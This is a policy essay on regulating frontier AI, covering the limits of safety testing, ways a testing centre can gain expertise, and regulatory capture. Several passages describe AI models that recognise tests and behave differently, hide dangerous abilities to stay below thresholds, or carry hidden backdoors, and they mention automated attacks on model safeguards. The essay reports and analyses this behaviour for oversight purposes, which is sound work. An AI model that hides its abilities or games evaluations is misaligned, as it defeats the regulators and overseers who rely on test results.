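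Testing a frontier model takes a lot of work. According to the Institute for Progress, testers must try different "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and instructions, to find the limits of what it can do. They may then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty. Researchers also have no reliable way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when triggered.

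Testers can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that does something dangerous in 1% of runs has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test runs without doing so, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But a model that does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs would pass the same test about three times in four. If customers then used it a million times a day, it would do something dangerous about 1,000 times a day. Even these estimates assume that the testers asked it to do the same kinds of things as customers would.

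Test results therefore give a regulator better grounds for ordering repairs than for certifying that a model is safe. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were real, even if its researchers missed others. A good result is weaker evidence because testers may have missed flaws, so officials should combine it with other safeguards, such as strong security and monitoring after release.

Developers use many of the same imperfect methods as regulators. They have more data and computing power and know their models better, but they can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability either. Because these methods are immature, there is reason to doubt a company's assurances as well as a regulator's.

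### The speed of change

Governments responded slowly to Mythos. The Institute for Progress argues that officials had more than a year of warning that AI was approaching the ability to carry out large cyberattacks by itself. Yet after the release, the White House had to set up a task force in a hurry, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The president's request of $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027 was already out of date because officials had prepared it before the release.

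UK AISI had a similar budget problem. In October 2025 DSIT planned to give it £60 million a year until 2030, just enough to "maintain current operations". A year later the government decided that this was too little.

However, a regulator only has to examine the most capable models from perhaps five to ten companies, not keep up with all AI research. Two small institutes have already tested dozens of such models. Keeping the tests current may be harder. METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models reliably, so the Institute for Progress seems optimistic in expecting that a test could run for many years before needing a major update. A regulator would need money for new tests every year.

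Regulators can also save time by agreeing in advance which changes do not need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe the changes it expects to make, and the agency reviews that plan once. The manufacturer needs new approval only if a change goes beyond the plan. Rost considers this the most transferable idea in the systems he compared. An AI regulator could allow routine updates but require a new assessment if a model gained the ability to run other programs or passed a certain score on a hacking test. This approach would fail if a model could hide its abilities and so appear to stay below the limit.

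Medical regulation also gives reason for concern. The FDA had approved more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but none that used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Listing expected changes is much easier for a program that reads X-rays than for a model that can do almost any office job.

Some incidents will happen too fast for any review, so governments also need people who can respond. Britain's 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that act against their operators' wishes, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Such a unit would be useful even for incidents that officials could not have predicted.

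### Would officials understand what they saw?

A regulator could have money, access, authority and good tests, and still fail to understand a very capable AI system. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that ideas about good government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough match between the mental abilities of those who govern and those they govern. A bank inspector knows less about a bank's loans than its staff do, but she can understand them once she reads the files. Disclosure would help her much less in following the reasoning of a system far more capable than she is.

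In his other April 2026 paper on this idea, Rost uses the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a trained statistician could understand it, so a court could solve the problem by ordering disclosure. A frontier model, however, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so even an official with its weights and complete training records might not know what it would do in ordinary use. Rost cites research in which models recognised tests with nearly 80% accuracy. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily cheat on it, though it would have to recognise the test to cheat deliberately.

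If most dangerous models recognise a test and hide their ability, officials could learn almost nothing from a pass. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 models have a hidden dangerous ability, and a test catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe models. Then 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test. Now suppose the test catches only 20 of the dangerous models because most of the others hide their ability. Then 80 dangerous models pass along with the 810 safe ones, and a model that passes has a 9% chance of being dangerous.

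Rost's evidence that more capable systems are harder to govern is weaker. He rated six arrangements, from sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, against six standards such as accountability and the ability to correct mistakes. He found the most problems in the voluntary commitments, which cover the most capable AI. But those commitments are also new and have no legal force, and Rost accepts that he cannot tell whether the problems came from the AI's capability, the commitments' newness or their lack of legal force. He also made all the ratings himself. UK AISI got its worst mark for having no power to make a company change or withhold a model, but Parliament could give it that power.

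The paper on cognitive comparability is mostly about a superintelligent AI that holds authority over people. Rost thinks better institutions could solve some of the resulting problems, but that others would need new political theory. A regulator today, however, oversees companies, which people still run. It can question those people, check a company's security and fine the company, even if nobody fully understands its model.

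The companies do not fully understand their models either. If a system is too complex for government experts to judge, the developer's engineers may also struggle to judge it, so complexity is not a reason to leave the decision to the developer.

Regulators often approve things that nobody completely understands. Doctors prescribed some medicines for decades before scientists knew how they worked, because trials had shown good results. Unlike a medicine, however, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Governing AI in the same way therefore depends on testers being able to detect or prevent such cheating, for example by reading a model's reasoning or watching how it behaves in real use. Testers have some ways to do this now, but it may become harder as models improve.

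If testers fail, governments will have to depend more on controls that require little understanding of the system. Rost notes that a regulator can order a company to shut down a system without knowing how it works. It can also limit which computers and networks the system may use. But officials still need some evidence to decide when to intervene. Without it, they could only choose between allowing most models and blocking most of them.

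### Regulate now, or build capacity first?

This evidence suggests that governments should develop expertise before using the powers that depend on it. It gives less support to leaving frontier AI unregulated for now, because some kinds of regulation need much less expertise than others.

A government can keep a register of developers, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers with a small staff. Officials would also learn about the industry from these measures, so delaying them would delay that learning. Compulsory testing needs a body closer in scale to the $84 million centre. Licensing needs the most skill, because officials have to judge whether a company has shown that its model is safe, and current tests cannot show this reliably. A government could begin by basing licences on things it can already check, such as how well a company protects its model from theft.

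Badly informed officials could also still interfere if AI were left unregulated. The US government shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it had no frontier AI regulator. A regulator with its own experts and a published procedure might have made a better decision, or at least explained it.

Calls to build capacity first can become an excuse for never regulating. Congress gave CAISI the same $10 million three years in a row while AI systems became much more capable. Legislators could avoid this by passing the basic duties immediately, setting dates for the stronger powers to take effect, and funding regulators to prepare for them.

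The two conclusions also have different implications for developers. Without regulation, developers would keep deciding what to disclose and who gets access to their systems, and would increasingly hire their own evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing would have in that case. If governments are trying to build capacity, developers should mainly give them information and access, because government testers need to learn on real systems.

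Developers can also support larger public budgets. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money, and the British industry association techUK has asked for more funding for UK AISI (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). This support is welcome, but neither institute can block a product, and companies might be less enthusiastic about an equally well-funded regulator that could.

Developers' help with writing rules is riskier when a regulator has little technical expertise, because its officials need the most advice and are the least able to notice when that advice mainly benefits the company giving it. The same risk arises if developers run the official safety tests. A regulator needs enough staff to repeat some of those tests itself, and to choose which ones without asking the company. With 20 or 30 technical employees, CAISI could do this for a few models a year, but probably not for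 every important release.

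## Can regulators gain expertise without depending on the companies they oversee?

A testing centre with 20 or 30 technical employees can get more expertise in at least seven ways. It can pay more, borrow staff, charge the industry fees, let companies' own engineers do the checking, rely on private auditors, accept donations, or use AI tools. Most of these make the centre depend on someone else. This matters most when a company can withdraw the help, or can reward and punish the people who provide it.

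### Special pay and faster hiring

In December 2025, CAISI advertised a research scientist job at $120,579 to $195,200 a year (NIST, *Apply on USAJobs*). UK AISI offers most of its technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 (AI Security Institute, *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement). OpenAI pays far more, according to *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026), which uses figures from the forms companies file when they hire skilled foreign workers.

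| Job | Yearly pay | On top of that |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI research scientist | $120,579 to $195,200 | Federal benefits |
| UK AISI researcher or engineer | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $88,000 to $196,000) | Pension contribution of 29% of base salary |
| OpenAI research scientist | $245,000 to $685,000 | Stock, averaging $1.5 million a year across all employees |

UK AISI's top salary, a base of £74,605 plus a technical allowance of £70,395, is almost the same as the top American one. It has still recruited people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a government can hire from the laboratories without matching their pay. UK AISI also advertises early access to models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, and a direct line to the prime minister's office. CAISI could offer some of these things, but its staff have not been free to publish their assessments since June.

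American agencies have more freedom over hiring and pay than they use. CAISI can already recruit without the usual ranking of candidates and extend an appointment for up to four years, according to NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. The Institute for Progress thinks senior researchers will need salaries above the ordinary maximum of $195,200, and points out that CAISI's parent institute has special pay scales for such researchers.

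An agency can also apply for "critical position pay", a higher salary for an exceptionally qualified expert. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (OPM), made this easier in August 2026. Under the new rules, an agency can ask for up to $253,100 without showing exceptional circumstances, and OPM can approve higher salaries without asking the president (Kupor, 2026, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*). But only 800 people across the government can receive this pay at once, and the president has set aside up to 400 of those places for staff who work on national security investments. Those staff can earn up to $400,000.

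The agency has to fund higher salaries itself. Raising five salaries from $195,200 to $400,000 would cost about $1 million a year, a tenth of CAISI's $10 million budget. Higher pay also doesn't protect staff from politicians. An agency can reduce or end critical position pay, and an employee who knew this when she accepted it cannot appeal. New CAISI employees may also serve a trial year, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies that keeping them advances the public interest. An expert whose findings embarrassed the White House might reasonably worry about losing the extra pay or the job.

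### Staff from the companies

A government can borrow people from AI companies or hire them for a few years. Tech Force, a US federal programme that began in December 2025, recruits technologists for one or two years. Some can take leave from their company to become full-time government employees and keep the deferred pay it owes them, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026). *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. By early June the government had hired about 200 technologists for more than 20 agencies, but only one had come directly from a partner company.

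Deferred pay makes it easier to recruit people but also gives them a stake in the company they left. Suppose an engineer on leave still has $1.5 million of her company's stock, and an unfavourable government test would cut its value by 5%. She would lose $75,000, more than a third of the highest ordinary CAISI salary. Federal law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. Without one, she could not work on her own company's models, or perhaps on those of its closest competitors. An agency with only five to ten developers to oversee would then lose much of the benefit of hiring her. It could require her to sell the stock instead, but Mahmood notes that this rule already discourages experts from joining.

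People who expect to return to industry may also go easy on a future employer. Economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But in research on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps because this demonstrated their skill. An AI evaluator could similarly impress a laboratory by finding its worst flaws, so returning to industry might do less harm than people fear. Making evaluators wait before joining a company they had tested would reduce the risk but deter some applicants.

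Mahmood proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. They could help in an emergency, but it would be hard to protect a company's secrets from someone who then returns to a competitor. Universities and non-profit laboratories are a safer source of staff, and an existing federal programme lets agencies borrow their employees and share the cost. The Institute for Progress thinks such assignments are useful only as a stopgap, because they couldn't supply enough people for even its $26 million version of CAISI.

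### Fees from the industry

Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992. In fiscal 2026, a company pays $4,682,003 to apply for approval of a new drug if the application needs clinical data, and half that if it does not, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies also pay $442,213 a year for each eligible approved product. The agency aims to raise 80% of the fee money from these yearly charges, which makes its income steadier. It pools the fees, so a company does not pay directly for its own review.

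The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from taxpayers on drug reviews, so companies paid about 77% of the cost. The money supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. The FDA also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco. Across the whole agency, fees supply $3.64 billion of the $7.07 billion budget for fiscal 2026, or 52%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The figures in that report imply that fee income has grown by 32% since fiscal 2021, while funding from Congress has grown by 4%.

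The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. BIO (2026), a biotechnology industry group, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay before Americans got medicines already on sale abroad.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The same 2002 study found that 3.5% of drugs approved in the first eight years of fees were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% in the eight years before, a difference too small to mean much. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated that faster approval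 had saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

Carpenter's finding is about deadlines, which Congress and the industry attached to the fees. An AI regulator could collect fees without promising quick decisions. But companies that pay usually want something in return. Drug companies can hold the FDA to standards such as prompt replies and a set number of meetings, though they do not buy approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Proposes Lowering Industry User Fees*.

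Drug companies also get a regular chance to renegotiate, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years. If it does not renew them by 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose the power to collect them. Congress also requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews, so that fees do not replace it. When public funding is tight, the FDA can be forced to cut other work to meet this minimum. FDA employees feared such cuts under a House budget proposal for 2026, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*.

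The FDA's tobacco programme is a better model for AI. Fees pay for all of its $688 million budget, and Congress does not have to renew them. Manufacturers pay largely according to market share, whether or not they want anything approved. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for the $84 million centre that the Institute for Progress designed. If five to ten companies split the levy equally, each would pay $8.4 million to $16.8 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Congress should set the formula in law so that no developer can bargain over its share after a bad test result.

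A levy still doesn't guarantee that an agency can hire. In fiscal 2025 the FDA's main drug centre filled only one of four new reviewer posts the fees were meant to fund, and the review programme ended the year with $414 million unspent.

### Letting company employees do the checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work. They check that a design meets the agency's rules and can approve parts of it on the agency's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers. This gives the FAA thousands of experts it could not afford to hire. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that ending the system would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

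Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and showed how delegation can fail. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. The FAA had handed the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

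The House transportation committee published its own findings in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Of the authorised employees who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

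Delegation had left the FAA with fewer than 50 staff in its Boeing office to oversee roughly 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and give them advisers inside the agency, and it banned companies from interfering with their work. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's revised system still left room for retaliation.

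The risks would be greater in AI. The FAA had decades of experience and detailed engineering standards when it delegated this work, yet it misjudged which parts to keep for itself. An AI agency has neither a settled standard for a safe model nor enough experts to notice what a company's testers leave out. If it let a developer's employees certify a model, it might learn about a dangerous test result only after an accident.

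### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Independent auditors can specialise in testing, work for several developers, and pay private-sector salaries. Both the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act rely on them. But an auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep that company happy.

Credit ratings are a good test of how much this matters. Investors once paid the agencies that rated companies' bonds. Moody's began charging the companies instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged the companies, and the gap closed after Standard & Poor's began charging them too.

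Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test new rules on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution.

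An AI regulator could copy all three changes. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right of access, but each developer would still choose and pay its own verifier. The regulator could instead assign verifiers from an approved list and pay them from a levy. Repeating the tests would be harder than in Gujarat, because measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than finding a hidden ability in a model. A small agency might choose one important result from each report and try to reproduce it.

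Evaluators can depend on a company even if it doesn't pay them. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. In 2025 it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testers, some of whom feared losing their accounts or being sued. Anthropic and OpenAI now promote outside evaluation, but they can limit evaluators' access or stop working with them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Evaluators may soften their reports to keep access to future models.

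### Donated money and computing power

The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could raise private money for NIST, CAISI's parent institute. According to the Institute for Progress, companies and charities could support fellowships and joint projects through the foundation that are difficult to run under government rules, while Congress would still pay for core work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* treats such a foundation as a fallback if Congress provides too little money. The bill will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

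Passing companies' money to a government agency through a foundation may not keep the two apart. Alcohol companies pledged about two-thirds of the money for a $100 million trial of moderate drinking, through the foundation that raises private funds for the US National Institutes of Health. In 2018 an internal inquiry found that agency staff had courted the industry and framed the study in a way that favoured a finding of health benefits, and the agency cancelled the trial.

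A NIST Foundation would be safer if it took no money from companies whose models CAISI tests, or if it put their gifts into a general fund and let scientists with no ties to donors decide how to spend it. With a general fund, a donor could still stop giving after a critical report. Losing student fellowships would do little harm, because the agency could survive without them. A gift that paid the salaries of the people who test the donor's models would be much more dangerous.

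Computing power raises similar problems. Anthropic promised the government computing power for research when it was trying to get Fable 5 back on the market. If government testers work on a company's machines, the company may be able to see which tests they run and train its next model to pass them.

The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a government testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the cluster would cost $3.4 million to $13.5 million a year to run continuously. A centre with $10 million could afford only the smallest cluster, which would take a third of its budget. But a modest increase in public funding would make donations unnecessary for most tests. Testing a model's weights on government machines would cost much more, because the government would have to protect the weights from foreign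 spies. The federation estimates that an enlarged centre with a highly secure facility would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up.

### AI tools for the regulator

AI could also help a small staff do more work. UK AISI's Misuse Red Team builds programs that automatically attack a model's safeguards, sometimes by having one language model write attacks on another. The team is also looking for ways to spot misuse that shows up only across several conversations.

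Automation helps most when a dangerous behaviour is rare. A model that behaves dangerously once in every 1,000 runs would probably pass 300 tests, but would have less than a 1% chance of passing 5,000. A team of 20 people could not run and read 5,000 long tests by hand for every new model, but a program could run them and pick out the suspicious ones for people to examine.

AI tools also make mistakes. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and some employees soon told CNN that it had cited nonexistent studies. Researchers have also found that language models tend to rate their own writing more highly than people do. A regulator that used a company's model to grade that company's tests could get results that favor the company, even if no one meant to deceive the regulator.

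Using one developer's model would also let that developer raise the price, change the model without warning, or cut off access. The regulator could avoid much of this by running an openly available model on its own computers, though that model might be weaker than the ones being tested. For harder work, the regulator could use models from several competing companies and look for disagreements between them. Either way, its staff would have to check a random sample of the results, including some that the models had marked as safe.

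### Which routes are best?

No study has compared all seven routes, so this ranking is a judgement. The routes ranked highest add the most expertise relative to how much they reduce regulators' independence from the companies.

| Rank | Route | Expertise added | Independence lost | Usable within two years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Special pay and faster hiring | High | Very little | Yes |
| 2 | AI tools on the agency's own computers | Moderate | Little | Yes |
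| 3 | A levy fixed by law | High, once the agency has hired people | Little | Only if Congress acts soon |
| 4 | Staff from AI companies | High | Moderate | Yes |
| 5 | Private auditors | High | Moderate if the agency assigns them, high if companies choose them | Partly |
| 6 | Donations | Low to moderate | Moderate | Computing power, yes; a foundation, probably not |
| 7 | Delegation to company employees | Very high | Very high | Yes, but unsafe |

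Better pay ranks first because it keeps expertise inside the agency, where no company can withdraw it. AI tools add less but rank second because they let the agency's existing staff do more. A levy would probably add more expertise than tools in the long run, but the agency would need a new law and then time to hire. Staff from AI companies rank below the levy because they bring current knowledge but also a financial interest, which the agency has to manage for each person. Auditors could supply more people than any other option except delegation, but evidence from credit ratings suggests they would be unreliable if the developers chose and paid them. Delegation would provide the most expertise immediately, but it ranks last because the agency would have to trust the company more on subjects it knew less about.

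A centre like CAISSI, with $10 million and a year or two to act, could start without waiting for Congress. It could use its direct-hire powers to fill a few senior posts and apply for critical position pay for them. It could recruit former AI lab staff who agree to sell their stock, and borrow university specialists while it looks for permanent employees. Engineers on leave from a company could teach the centre's staff how models work or help build general tools, but they should not judge their employer's models or a competitor's. The centre could also begin automating its tests now, and ask Congress for a levy and the power to assign auditors.

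The centre should make its senior hires first. Without them, nobody there could tell whether an auditor had missed something, a borrowed engineer's advice was sound, or an automated test had measured the right thing.

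## Does cooperation let companies shape the rules in their own favour?

AI developers can shape rules in their own favour without bribing anyone or acting in bad faith. A company that helps draft a safety rule usually knows more about the subject than the officials do, and it may gain or lose a great deal from the wording. This creates the problem of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists and political scientists have studied capture in other industries for more than 50 years, but they still disagree about how common it is and what would prove it.

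### From Stigler to a stricter test

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, but people now associate the idea with him more than with anyone else.

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, began with the state's power to compel people. An industry can ask the state to use that power to subsidise it, limit new competitors, suppress rival products (as butter producers wanted to do with margarine), or fix prices. He thought firms would often prefer limits on competitors to cash, because new firms would enter the industry and claim a share of the cash. By his figures, limits on oil imports cost American consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash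 would have been worth as much to the industry. Voters put up with this because they can't vote on every issue separately. They elect representatives with wide discretion, and an industry with a lot at stake has more reason to press those representatives than a citizen who loses a few dollars does.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. If railways had influenced the laws, the limits should have been strictest where the average rail journey was short, and he found that they were. Texas and Louisiana also set a lower limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations than for trucks that served only one.

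Stigler inferred a rule's purpose largely from who gained by it. This is a weakness because every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a researcher can always find a beneficiary, whether or not the rule was meant to help them. An essay on ProMarket, a site run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, also criticises his claim that regulation serves industry "as a rule".

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. Anyone who alleges capture should:

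1. Say what the public interest is, in terms that other people could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

A historical study found no evidence of improper pressure in one famous case of alleged industry influence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers attributed this to the quiet influence of existing stations. According to the study, which Moss and Carpenter describe in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and manufacturers.

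The first part of the test is hard to apply to AI. Carpenter suggests on ProMarket that researchers could infer the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, but Congress has passed none on frontier AI. The third part may miss guilty companies, because few people write down that they mean to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, and think false accusations are the more common mistake. Their standard suits a historian deciding whether capture happened, but a legislator designing a new agency shouldn't wait for that much proof before guarding against it.

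Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak capture, where industry influence makes a rule less valuable but the public is still better off with it, and strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. Suppose a rule would prevent $10 billion of harm and cost $4 billion. If lobbying removed $2 billion of its value, the public would still gain $4 billion, so abolishing the rule would make things worse. If lobbying removed $7 billion, the public would lose $1 billion, and it would be better to scrap the rule or start again. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. Nobody can confidently estimate the benefits of a rule against AI catastrophes, so people may not be able to agree which kind of capture they are looking at.

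Stigler worried mostly about industries that want regulation. Carpenter and Moss think industries now more often try to weaken it, which they call corrosive capture. One way to do this is to have federal rules preempt state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. An AI company that wanted weak rules could likewise support a federal law mainly because it would override state laws.

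### What researchers have found about AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' management of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The interviews are useful for knowing where to look for company influence, but 17 people's impressions aren't enough to establish how often companies actually changed a rule.

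Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, instead examined the written comments that US federal agencies usually invite from the public when they consider a new rule. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to find and classify the sources each one cited. They wanted to know whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information that nobody else could match.

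Businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. In comments of the same length, trade associations, civil society groups, government bodies and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Only individuals cited fewer. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

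The finding is narrow because citations can miss a developer's main advantage, which is its unpublished knowledge. A developer can describe an internal test without citing anything. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so the industry may argue its case better than companies' own comments suggest. The researchers could not test whether any comment had changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not become rules.

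They also counted how often organisations cited their own work. Just 38 organisations made 55% of these citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. An official who receives such a paper can't assume that independent experts have checked it.

Companies can influence officials through their safety work as well as through their comments. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, if a developer invents a test for dangerous behaviour and publishes good results, an official with no test of her own may adopt it. The developer has then helped decide what counts as safe. Their argument is about the effects safety work can have, and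 doesn't establish that companies do it to gain influence. The test might also be the best one available. The official should ask which dangers it leaves out, and whether anyone without a stake in the result has tried it.

AI companies and their investors also spend money on politics, but they don't all support the same side. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national framework instead of differing state laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Much of it came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. These election figures are early commitments, not totals for the 2026 campaign.

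Spending on this scale is clear evidence that companies are trying to influence the rules, but not that they have succeeded. It also shows that companies in the industry want different things. Anthropic's spending may serve its own interests, because a company that already tests its models carefully would lose less from a testing law than its competitors would. Sincere campaigners and a company that expects to profit can support the same rule, and the rule may still be a good one.

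California's SB 53 is the closest thing to a documented case. Winshell reported that legislators weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied. Anyone who blames the companies would still have to show that the lobbying caused the change, since the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before and legislators may have wanted to avoid another veto. They would also have to show that the missing provisions would have done more good than harm.

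### Do the rules shut out small companies and open models?

WLRN reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Stigler might have replied that industries often ask for regulation because they expect it to harm others rather than themselves.

A safety rule can protect large companies even if nobody designed it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from Sam Peltzman, another economist who worked on capture theory. The US Food and Drug Administration requires trials that established drug companies can afford more easily than small innovators can. The financial reforms that Congress passed in 2010 made banks safer but also imposed costs that led many smaller banks to leave the market.

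The same could happen in AI, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. If a safety framework, a reporting team and an outside audit cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, 2% for one that brings in $500 million, and 10% for one that brings in $100 million.

The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would exempt the $100 million company from their main duties. It would also avoid the FRONTIER Act's audits unless it had spent very heavily on AI development. The charge that these laws exclude small competitors is therefore weak. Stigler's data also included a case in which politics favoured small firms. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%.

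The charge is stronger against the European Union's rules for the most capable models, which apply above a threshold of computing power, whatever the developer's revenue. Ball, who proposed voluntary private certification, warns that a fixed threshold will come to cover smaller firms as the technology advances. If a training run at the threshold costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years (both illustrative figures), the same run will cost $12.5 million in six years. Many more companies could then afford it and fall under the rules, even though their models might no longer be unusually dangerous. A revenue test would protect those companies, but it would also exempt rich laboratories with no sales.

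Revenue thresholds do not help large developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and that the developer often cannot monitor what they do. If a law required every developer to watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model, a company that published a model's weights could not comply. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from such a law. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it, so regulators might have good reason to stop its publication.

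A regulator could judge an open model's danger directly instead of banning it automatically. The developer could show that, even without safeguards, the model gives attackers little help beyond what they can already get. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, though he expected that this might change. Closed developers should not be the ones to decide when the risks outweigh the benefits.

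### Is the FINRA-style proposal an example of capture?

Demis Hassabis runs a leading AI developer, and the heads of several others praised his proposal for an industry-funded regulator, so critics might suspect capture. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture gives a more complicated result.

To judge whether companies have shaped the rules in their own favour, we first need to define the public interest. One reasonable definition is that regulation should reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe as long as the extra safety outweighs the drawbacks. Some people would give more weight to speed or open access, but the definition is clear enough for them to dispute.

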